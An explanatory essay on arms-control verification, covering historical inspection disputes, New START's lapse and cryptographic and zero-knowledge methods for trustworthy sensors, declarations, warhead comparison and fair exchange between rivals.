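Coe and Vaynman find real cases that resemble each row of the table. In the first, both sides would have gained from a deal but did not reach one. Iraq had suspended its work on banned weapons by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. It mostly blocked visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Giving inspectors enough access to satisfy the United States might therefore have got Saddam killed, but most American officials thought he refused because he had weapons to hide. The inspectors worked for the United Nations, so even a nominally neutral verifier is little help if one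 side can infiltrate it.

Between the world wars, Britain had a different weakness to hide. France wanted any limits on armies and air forces to include inspections, because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was complying. The Admiralty warned the British cabinet that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Inspectors would have shown France that Britain could not honour its guarantee against a German attack. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build in places that spies could watch.

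The other two rows come from the Cold War. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 because the Americans thought it needed inspections. SALT I succeeded after satellites improved. In the INF talks, the United States replaced its proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections with permanent monitoring of one factory. Around the same time, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

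The Soviet change of mind is also the weakest point in the evidence. Coe and Vaynman judge the danger of access mostly from what officials said about it, but a leader who wants a treaty for other reasons will tend to find the risks of inspection acceptable, and Gorbachev plainly wanted one. The Iraqi case is stronger because Saddam discussed the danger privately with his senior officials, and the Americans later captured recordings of those discussions. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but it does not show that the trade-off caused all of the arming in them.

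### How a technology affects the trade-off

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology being limited, and Vaynman and Volpe single out two of its properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how developers make and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need more access when distinguishability is low, but less access is safe when integration is high, because an inspector who comes to look at one thing will see many others.

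| | Niche uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear materials: intrusive inspections, but tolerable ones | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose too many military secrets. Their example is the failure of three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled what each spacecraft was for, but by then both armed forces depended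 on satellites for much of their work, and the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures could create "an unacceptable risk".

Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviets launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from similar pads, so inspectors would have had to visit both. By 1971, the missiles stood in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Better satellites and more distinct rockets probably both helped. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, rivals could also make a deal easier to check by agreeing to build permitted systems that look different from banned ones.

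Researchers tested the theory on 24 technologies and 29 episodes, covering every kind of weapon that met their definition. This is better than picking convenient examples, although they also classified each one themselves. Only two technologies fell into the most favourable category, so there is little evidence about it.

### Biological weapons

Biotechnology is the hardest case in the dead zone, and the only one with a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required little more of it.

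The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that the Soviets set up soon afterwards. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible until they investigated in the city in the early 1990s.

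The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In January 1991, under private pressure from Washington and London, the Soviets let American and British experts visit four sites. The visitors saw things hard to explain as civilian research, such as a chamber for testing explosives, but their hosts said the work was defensive. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. One of its members, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, later wrote that the tour convinced him the United States had no offensive programme.

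In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another, with military sites to follow. Western teams visited former Biopreparat sites, and Russian teams visited private ones, including plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the visits had lapsed by the mid-1990s.

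Reciprocity had helped the INF Treaty because both sides had similar things to show and hide, but here it hindered inspection. Western governments wanted to see military laboratories in Russia, while the matching Russian demands fell partly on companies that had never made weapons and had valuable processes to protect. The Russian military probably had something to hide and Saddam did not, but their refusals to allow access looked much the same from outside.

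Later negotiators tried to add a verification protocol to the convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. He thinks the technology itself made these disputes harder to settle. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector has to look closely at it and its surroundings, which may reveal a company's most valuable secret.

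### Two rivals with a joint agency

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme with enrichment plants outside international inspection, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. Their presidents began by visiting each other's plants. In 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Both governments report their stocks of nuclear material to the agency, which checks the reports by sending Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones.

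Under the INF Treaty, each side's inspectors reported to their own government. ABACC's inspectors come from the two national programmes, but during a visit they work for a joint body that both governments help to run. Because both governments have a part in every finding, an accusation should be harder to dismiss as the other side's propaganda, though ABACC has not had to handle a major breach.

Nuclear material suits this kind of arrangement. As Vaynman and Volpe describe it, its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but it has few uses overall, so inspectors have to examine it closely but learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Brazil still had a design to protect. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and inspectors had to accept a partial view.

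ABACC is encouraging, but two dominant rivals could not simply copy it. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a bomb, their relations were already improving, and both had recently returned to civilian rule. They also have a neutral verifier, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the same material under an agreement the four parties signed in December 1991.

### New START and its aftermath

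The longest recent test of mutual inspection between the two largest nuclear powers was New START, which took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At those bases, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads under covers that hid their shape. The two sides made 328 inspections in all.

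The United States and Russia halted New START inspection visits by mutual agreement in 2020 because of Covid-19, and never resumed them. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the American non-profit NTI. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to keep to its limits. His reason was the war in Ukraine, where the United States was supporting the Ukrainian side, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian nuclear bomber base two months earlier, so Russia had some reason to fear what inspectors might pass on. But Russia also used access to bargain. Putin's conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms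 control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

The United States retaliated in kind by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors. The penalty was proportionate, but it left both sides knowing less about each other.

American satellites could still observe silos, submarines and bomber bases, but not how many warheads each missile carried. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the US State Department could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024. It judged, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that Russia had not engaged in "any large-scale activity" above the limits, but was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. Without inspections, the United States could therefore rule out a breakout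 but not a small breach, and that may be enough for arsenals of this size.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing the treaty's limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to believe it would. Later that month, a State Department official said he knew of no such informal understanding, according to the news report *State Department Official*.

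Lavrov was describing a self-enforcing agreement of the simplest kind, with no signature and no inspections. Both countries have spare warheads and missiles with room for them, and without inspections either side can load the warheads without the other seeing it. Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, said the day after New START expired that the United States could use its "non-deployed nuclear capacity" if the president ordered it. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators of the treaty, warned the Senate that Russia might load its spare warheads faster if the United States began to exceed the limits.

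By summer Russian officials sounded less hopeful. In July the deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that Washington had chosen an arms race, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026) reported a more careful statement by Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva. He conceded that the United States had not officially announced any increase in warheads, but said it had confirmed its readiness to load its spare ones and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Both men were describing American intentions, which is perhaps all either side can describe with confidence when it cannot count the other's warheads.

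Talks on a replacement have hardly begun. The Kremlin's spokesman said in September that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The United States also wants to limit China, whose stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 to just over 600 warheads. China has never accepted limits on its strategic weapons.

On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi Jinping left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi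 and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

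## Evidence that neither side can forge

A state can monitor its rival all year by leaving an instrument where its inspectors could not stay. In the late 1970s, while the United States was negotiating further limits on underground nuclear tests, the American weapons laboratory Sandia built an unattended seismic station in under 18 months, according to its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*.

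A station on the rival's soil sends its readings through territory the rival controls. The host could replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day, and the owner could use the station to send home secrets. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked for years on how two sides that expect each other to cheat could both trust such readings.

### A sensor on the rival's soil

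Protecting the instrument itself is the easier part. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes seismometers in a steel tube that engineers lower into a borehole and bury in concrete. Anyone who tries to dig them out will shake them, so the seismometers themselves detect the tampering.

Protecting the data is harder. The owner must know that the readings are genuine, and the host must be able to read everything the station sends, so the owner cannot simply encrypt the readings.

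Suppose instead that the station sends each reading openly, along with a check value computed from the reading and a secret key. The owner repeats the calculation with the same key. A forger without the key has one chance in 65,536 of guessing a 16-bit check value. The host can forge readings if it has the key, but without the key it can't tell whether the check value is really a coded message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a compromise in which the host receives each key just after the message has gone out, but by then any hidden information has also been sent. The owner has the key in every version, so it could also invent an explosion and accuse the host.

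Digital signatures solve most of this by using two keys. The station signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. In an example with very small numbers, the station signs a reading by raising it to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. For a reading of 4, 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. To check it, the host cubes 16, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the reading.

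The host knows the 3 and the 33 but not the 7, so it can check signatures but not make them. With numbers this small, the host could work out the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real systems use numbers about 600 digits long, which are thought to be too large for anyone to factor.

The owner must not know the private key either. Otherwise it could forge readings, or disown an inconvenient one by claiming that a defector had stolen the key. Anderson reports that the package was therefore designed to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. A later Sandia sensor, described in a presentation (Sandia National Laboratories, 2019), also numbers its messages so that nobody can pass off old readings as new, and destroys its private key if it detects tampering.

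### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons found a flaw in this kind of scheme while working on a different problem. Simmons (1998) recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos at random, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether a missile was there and sign the report, and the Americans would pass it on to Moscow.

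The plan was safe only if a report contained nothing but that one answer. Ten extra bits could identify one silo among 1,000, and Simmons realised that the signature could carry them.

In his simplest example, the sensor has two private keys instead of one. Signatures made with either key pass the public test and yield the same message. The host runs the test, sees the message it expected and lets the report through. The sensor's owner, who knows both keys, can work out which one the sensor used. The first key means 0 and the second means 1. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. A sensor that leaked one bit per report would give away its silo after ten reports.

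Some ordinary signature schemes can hide much longer messages. In Taher ElGamal's scheme, the signer picks a new random number for each signature, so every message has a vast number of valid signatures. Simmons showed that the signer can replace the random number with a secret message, which can be as long as the open one. An accomplice who knows the private key can recover the secret message, but to anyone else the signature looks like any other.

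One remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each reading. In the example with 33, only one number from 0 to 32 is a valid signature for a reading of 4, so the signature cannot carry any other information. A sensor might still send information through the timing of its reports, but the host could prevent this by forwarding them on a fixed schedule.

The United States never moved its missiles around in this way, apparently because of the cost. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) mentions a reader who doubts parts of the background story and suspects that Simmons confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. The article also reports that the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, thought the trick would have been easy to prevent in practice, but that all the experts had approved the plan before Simmons saw it.

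### Committing to a list

Signatures protect data that a state has agreed to hand over, but a state may also want to promise data without handing it over yet. Philippe, Glaser and Felten consider the talks between the United States and North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). Washington wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start, but Pyongyang saw such a list as a set of targets.

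One proposal is a commitment scheme, a cryptographic method that lets someone fix a value now, keep it hidden, and reveal it later without being able to change it. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the hash of a text, but nobody should be able to recover the text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose two rivals each have four missile sites. Each writes one line per site, adds a long random number to it, and publishes the hash of the line. One side's entries might look like this.

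| Entry | Secret line | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northern base, 12 missiles, first random number | Hash 1 |
| 2 | Coastal base, 6 missiles, second random number | Hash 2 |
| 3 | Forest base, 8 missiles, third random number | Hash 3 |
| 4 | Southern base, 10 missiles, fourth random number | Hash 4 |

The rival chooses entry 3. The first side reveals that entry, including its random number, and the rival computes its hash and compares it with the published one. Inspectors then go to the forest base and count. If they find 11 missiles, the first side cannot claim it had declared 11 all along.

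The scheme is *hiding* because the rival cannot read the other three lines from their hashes. Without the random numbers, the rival could hash "Coastal base, 1 missile", "Coastal base, 2 missiles" and so on until one matched. The scheme is also *binding* because the first side cannot find a different line that fits a hash it has already published.

A binding declaration makes random inspection worthwhile. Suppose a state declares 150 sites and lies about 15 of them. A rival that picks ten entries at random has a 66 percent chance of picking at least one false entry, because the state cannot correct the list after learning which sites it must open. If the state chose the order itself, it could open the honestly declared sites first. Philippe et al. expect North Korea to prefer choosing the order.

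Publishing one hash per site would reveal the number of sites. The proposal for North Korea avoids this by dividing the map into 151,200 grid points and making an entry for each, including the empty ones. The state hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one top hash remains, and publishes only that one. To open an entry, it reveals the entry and the 18 neighbouring hashes along the path to the top. The rival can then recompute the top hash without learning anything about any other place.

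A commitment does not make a declaration true. The Soviet Union could have committed to its INF lists even though they left out its SS-23s. Finding what a state left out still takes satellites, spies or defectors, but a commitment makes their discoveries more useful. If the United States suspected a site in some valley, it could ask North Korea to open the entry for that grid point. North Korea would have to show either a declared site, which inspectors could visit later, or an entry reading "empty", which would justify a special inspection.

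When both sides hold sealed lists, they also have to decide who opens an entry first (the problem of fair exchange) and how to choose entries at random without a neutral party (two-party coin tossing).

### Proving a warhead genuine without showing it

Opening an entry reveals everything in it, and some secrets are too sensitive to reveal at any stage. A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces the other side a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a state might prove that the numbers in its sealed entries add up to no more than 1,550 without opening any. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track individual warheads, and presents this as a way to avoid intrusive inspections. But a proof about records cannot show that the object in a bunker is the one in the records,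 or that it is a warhead.

New START's inspectors could assume that the covered objects they counted were warheads, because a state gains little by deploying dummies. But in a deal to dismantle warheads, a state could cheat by handing over fakes and keeping the real ones. Inspectors would need to test each object, but a measurement that could confirm a warhead was real would also reveal its design.

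*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains its solution with marbles. A host has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number.

1. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets. The two buckets in a pair hold the same large, randomly chosen number of marbles.
2. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts them to check that each pair matches.
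3. The host pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, which the inspector has not counted.
4. The inspector counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, so were the bags.

The inspector learns almost nothing about the bags because the totals consist mostly of marbles that were already in the buckets. If one bag held five marbles fewer, the host would need a pair of buckets that differed by five to hide the shortage. The inspector would leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten, and repeating the procedure would soon expose the cheat.

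The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers propose shining a neutron beam through the object onto detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would block from reaching it. In this invented example, 1,000 neutrons would reach each detector if nothing were in the way.

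| Detector | Preload | Through a genuine warhead | Total | Through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Right | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 620 | 1,120 |

A genuine warhead gives a count of 1,000 everywhere, the same result as an empty beam with no preload. The inspector could have predicted this before the test, so seeing it reveals nothing about the design. Real counts vary by chance, typically by about 32, but the size of this variation doesn't depend on the design either. A difference of 120 is nearly four times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

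The host could still cheat by preloading detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set to use on the object under test and which to use on a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. A host that has made one set to suit a fake gets the pairing it needs only half the time. The fake would pass five rounds about 3 percent of the time, in line with the 95 percent confidence that Glaser (2015) gave in a talk at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

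### From simulation to experiment

The 2014 results came from calculations, but Philippe, Goldston and colleagues later built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood and fired neutrons at them. Seven detectors stood behind the cubes, each filled with a substance in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. They repeated each test ten times and added up the bubbles, expecting a total of 1,191 per detector.

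They tested one object identical to the reference and four fakes. The identical object's totals varied no more than chance would produce. Three fakes were easy to spot. One had its cubes swapped from left to right, one had an extra steel cube, and one was missing a steel cube. The fourth had aluminium in place of a single steel cube, and a genuine object would deviate that much by chance 1.3 percent of the time. If the two sides rejected every object that deviated this much, they would also reject about 13 of every 1,000 genuine warheads.

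The experiment supports the basic physics, but it tested metal cubes, which are very different from a warhead. The researchers used no nuclear material and tested only one orientation and one neutron energy. More bubbles or repeated tests would separate fakes from genuine objects more clearly. In the researchers' example, a host presents ten objects to a test that misses a wrong pairing 10 percent of the time. The best cheating strategy escapes detection 19 percent of the time after one round and less than 4 percent of the time after two.

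A fake warhead could have the right shape but the wrong kind of uranium or plutonium, so later work has tried to tell isotopes apart. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at characteristic energies. Simulations in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018) suggested that a comparison based on these energies could take less than a second. The experiment in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) then showed that such a comparison could work. The host puts a filter in the beam without telling the inspector what it contains, so the inspector can infer at most the combined contents of the object and the filter. The combined amount of plutonium is an upper limit on the amount in the warhead, but one or two kilograms in the filter would make that limit too high to be useful.

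In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), written for Sandia, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the 2014 proposal and worried that honest mistakes could reveal information about the warhead. If the beam stayed off, the detectors would show only the preload, from which the inspector could reconstruct an image of the warhead. If the object were slightly out of place, its edges would show. Small errors could also add up over many inspections, even if each test looked flat. The proof is therefore zero-knowledge only when everything goes right, but the risk of a leak also gives a host with secrets to protect a reason not to cheat.

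A successful test may also convince only the people in the room. In cryptography, the record of a zero-knowledge proof normally persuades nobody else, because the two participants could have made it up together. Marleau and colleagues point out that governments want evidence that does persuade others. An inspector who is sure that a warhead is real still has to convince a parliament and allies.

### The first genuine warhead

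All these comparisons show only that two objects are alike. "You just need to know that one warhead is good", Alexander Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). Marleau and colleagues answer that it may be very hard to establish that even one is genuine. Even if every object the host had ever declared passed the test, they could all be identical empty containers.

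The usual suggestion is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspector picks without warning. The inspected state could not know which missile the inspector would pick, so to have an even chance of supplying a fake reference, it would have to disarm half its missiles by putting dummies on them. This argument is good when applied to long-range missiles but weaker for short-range weapons that armies keep in storage, where using dummies would not disarm the owner.

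The inspectors must then ensure that nobody swaps the reference warhead for as long as the deal lasts, because every later comparison requires it. It would probably stay in its owner's country, under seals and cameras that both sides trust. Each type of warhead would need its own reference. None of this helps to find warheads that a state hides from inspectors.

Inspectors could use an information barrier instead of zero-knowledge methods to measure the first warhead. A machine examines the warhead fully but shows only a green or red light. The weakness of this method is that both sides have to trust the machine.

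### Who builds the instrument

If the host builds such a machine, the inspector will suspect that the light always turns green, and if the inspector builds it, the host will suspect that it records the warhead's design. A neutral supplier would solve the problem, but two dominant rivals don't have one.

The two sides can start by designing the machine together, so that each knows what every part is for. The builder could still add something that isn't in the design. Anderson describes proposals for the seismic sensors in which one side builds several copies and the other picks some to take apart. If the builder rigs one of ten copies and the other side dismantles nine and uses the tenth, there is a 10 percent chance that the rigged copy is the one used. Philippe and colleagues include a similar step for the bubble detectors, in which the inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the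 others home to check them.

Random selection works only if dismantling a copy would reveal the hidden part. If the builder rigs all ten copies, a feature that the inspecting side's laboratory cannot recognise in one copy will escape it in all nine that it examines. The builder's chance of escaping detection is therefore higher than the roughly 1 in 500 that would result from nine independent examinations, each with a 50 percent chance of finding the hidden part.

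Modern chips make this a serious possibility. A hidden function might stay inactive until the machine receives a particular 64-bit code. Trying every possible code at a million a second would take more than half a million years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a related method, in which testers feed the same unusual inputs to several radiation detectors and look for one that behaves differently. This may catch a machine that someone altered after delivery, but it would miss a change the builder made to every copy, because all the detectors would behave the same way.

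Bubble detectors avoid much of this risk because they contain no electronics. But somebody has to count the bubbles, and Marleau and colleagues doubt that inspectors could easily do this without a computer.

For data sent from a distance, Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) proposes chaining together two or more authentication channels instead of having both sides share one trusted device. Each side needs to trust only the part it supplied, and a forger would need the cooperation of every party. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but it covers only what happens to the data after measurement, because he assumed that the sensor measures correctly.

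The device also has to resist tampering during the years the host holds it. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, call systems that depend on a secret key brittle, because anyone who extracts the key can imitate the device perfectly. A host with the key could sign false readings that showed no activity while it tested bombs, and the owner would see nothing wrong. Pierson and Robertson suggest identifying devices by physical features that are hard to copy, though checking such features requires processing much more data.

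### When the mathematics fails

Digital signatures and commitments are secure only if certain calculations are as hard as they look, and nobody has proved that they are. Anyone who found a fast way to factor 600-digit numbers could forge a real signature of the kind shown earlier.

Such assumptions have failed before. In 1984, Simmons gave a conference presentation of the paper he published in 1985, in which he hid messages in two signature schemes. J. M. Pollard broke one of the schemes a week later. Researchers have also produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, once a standard hash function. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says that each AI company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but does not name the algorithms.

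The damage depends on which part of the cryptography breaks. If signatures fail, the host can forge readings from then on, and the owner has to replace a device buried under concrete in the host's country. If commitments stop being binding, both sides can publish new ones with a better hash function. If commitments stop hiding their contents, the loss is permanent, because the rival has kept the old hashes and can use them to read the old lists.

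No commitment scheme can guarantee both secrecy and binding against a rival with unlimited computing power. If only one list fits the published value, such a rival could find it by trying every possible list. If several lists fit, the side that made the commitment could find another one and switch. A list of missile sites may have to stay secret for decades, but the commitment needs to bind only until inspectors have checked the list. Two rivals should therefore probably prefer a scheme that keeps the list secret however much computing power the other side has.

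The two rivals also don't need to agree on which hash function to trust. Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggest letting each side choose one and combining the two functions so that the commitment stays binding as long as either function is sound.

The neutron comparison relies on the assumption that no fake can match a real warhead at every angle and neutron energy the inspector might choose, not on the difficulty of a calculation. Researchers have so far checked this assumption only in simulations and with simple objects.

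## Exchanging commitments without a middleman

Two rivals with sealed lists of missile sites still have to decide who opens an entry first, and the side that goes first may get nothing back. The same problem comes up whenever two sides swap signatures, secrets or concessions. Computer scientists have studied a simple form of it, in which two parties who cannot sue each other swap digital items.

### Why one side always gets ahead

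In a fair exchange, either both parties receive what they were promised or neither does. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, add that each party must be able to end the exchange without the other's help. In their example, a seller sends a letter saying that the buyer will own a property, and owe the price, as soon as the buyer signs. Nobody can end up with both the property and the money. But the buyer may sign tomorrow or in ten years, and until then the seller can't sell to anyone else. A government that has ratified a treaty is in a similar position while it waits for its rival to ratify.

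A trusted middleman makes fair exchange easy, because both parties can send their items to the middleman, who checks them and passes them on. In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued that two parties cannot exchange fairly without one. Suppose Alice and Bob are swapping signatures on a contract, and the twelfth message is the first to give Alice enough information to produce Bob's signature. Bob must have sent that message, since Alice learns nothing from her own. The message that first gives Bob enough to produce Alice's signature must likewise come from Alice, so it cannot be the twelfth. One of them can therefore produce the other's signature first and then stop sending messages. Michael Rabin independently made the same argument about swapping secrets.

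Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner gave a different reason in 1999, which applies even if nobody cheats. In a network where messages can take any length of time, a party that hears nothing cannot tell whether its partner has crashed or the connection is slow, so it never knows when it is safe to give up.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

Two rivals who want to pick inspection sites at random need a coin toss that neither controls. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple in different cities who want to decide who gets the car by tossing a coin. The following example shows his method with numbers far smaller than the 160-digit ones he proposed.

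1. Bob picks two prime numbers, 7 and 11, and sends Alice their product, 77.
2. Alice picks 10, squares it, divides by 77 and sends Bob the remainder, 23.
3. Four numbers below 77 give that remainder, and they form two pairs that add up to 77: 10 with 67, and 32 with 45. Bob can find all four because he knows the primes, but he can't tell which one Alice picked. He guesses a pair.
4. Alice reveals the 10. Bob wins if he guessed its pair.

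Alice cannot claim that she picked 32, because she would first have to find it, which is as hard as factoring 77. This is because anyone who knows both 10 and 32 can take their difference, 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Her first message is therefore a cryptographic commitment.

Alice knows the result after step 3, but Bob learns it only after step 4, so she can hang up if she has lost. Blum proposed that both sign their messages so that a judge could order Alice to finish. Without a judge, they could agree that whoever hangs up loses the car. But Bob could then cut the line after guessing and blame Alice, and nobody could tell who was lying.

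Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no two-party coin-flipping protocol can stay perfectly fair if one party may quit early and leave the other to announce a result alone. If a protocol takes r rounds of messages and honest parties always agree on the result, one party can cheat to shift the other's chance of announcing heads away from 50 percent by at least 1/(8r + 2). With ten rounds, the shift is at least 1.2 percentage points.

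The proof uses the fact that at every point in the protocol, each side must have a fallback, the result it would announce if the other quit at that moment. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. At the end they always match. The chance of a match therefore has to rise from 1/2 to 1 over the 2r messages, an average of 1/(4r) per message.

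At some point in the exchange, one side's fallback, the result it would declare if the other side quit, is closer to the final result than the other's. That side can exploit this without lying. If it wants heads, it checks its own fallback. When the fallback is heads, it sends one more message and then quits. When the fallback is tails, it quits at once. Cleve listed 4r + 1 ways of quitting an exchange of r rounds, nearly all of this kind, and showed that they shift the result by at least 1/(8r + 2) on average, so at least one of them must shift it by that much.

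For more than twenty years, the best protocol known repeated Blum's toss many times and took the majority result. Halving the bias that way takes four times as many rounds. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, found a protocol that needs only twice as many. The two sides' computers jointly choose a round that neither side knows. Before that round, each side receives random bits unrelated to the result, and from then on both receive the real result. If one side quits, the other announces the last bit it received.

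A cheat gains nothing by quitting before the secret round, because the bits so far are unrelated to the result, and after that round it is too late to change the result. It has to quit in the secret round itself, which it can only guess, so its influence is at most 1/(2r). A refinement lowers this to about 1/(4r), roughly twice Cleve's minimum. With 100 rounds, a cheat could raise its chance of heads from 50 percent to about 50.25 percent, which hardly matters when the coin decides which missile base to visit.

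This trick doesn't work for signatures or keys. A meaningless bit looks just like a real one, but anyone can check a signature when it arrives, so the first side to receive a valid one knows that it is time to quit.

### What two parties can compute fairly

As Gordon (2010) explains in *On Fairness in Secure Computation*, Cleve's theorem also rules out a fair swap of single bits. If two sides could fairly swap random bits, they could toss a perfectly fair coin by calling it heads whenever the bits matched.

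*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness. Cryptographers had long taken the earlier result to mean that they could not. Suppose states A and B each have a missile level from 1 to 6 and want to learn only whether A's is higher. After a set-up phase, they exchange messages in six rounds, and each state learns the answer in the round that matches its own level. If A quits in round k before B has learned the answer, B assumes that A's level is k and works out the answer itself.

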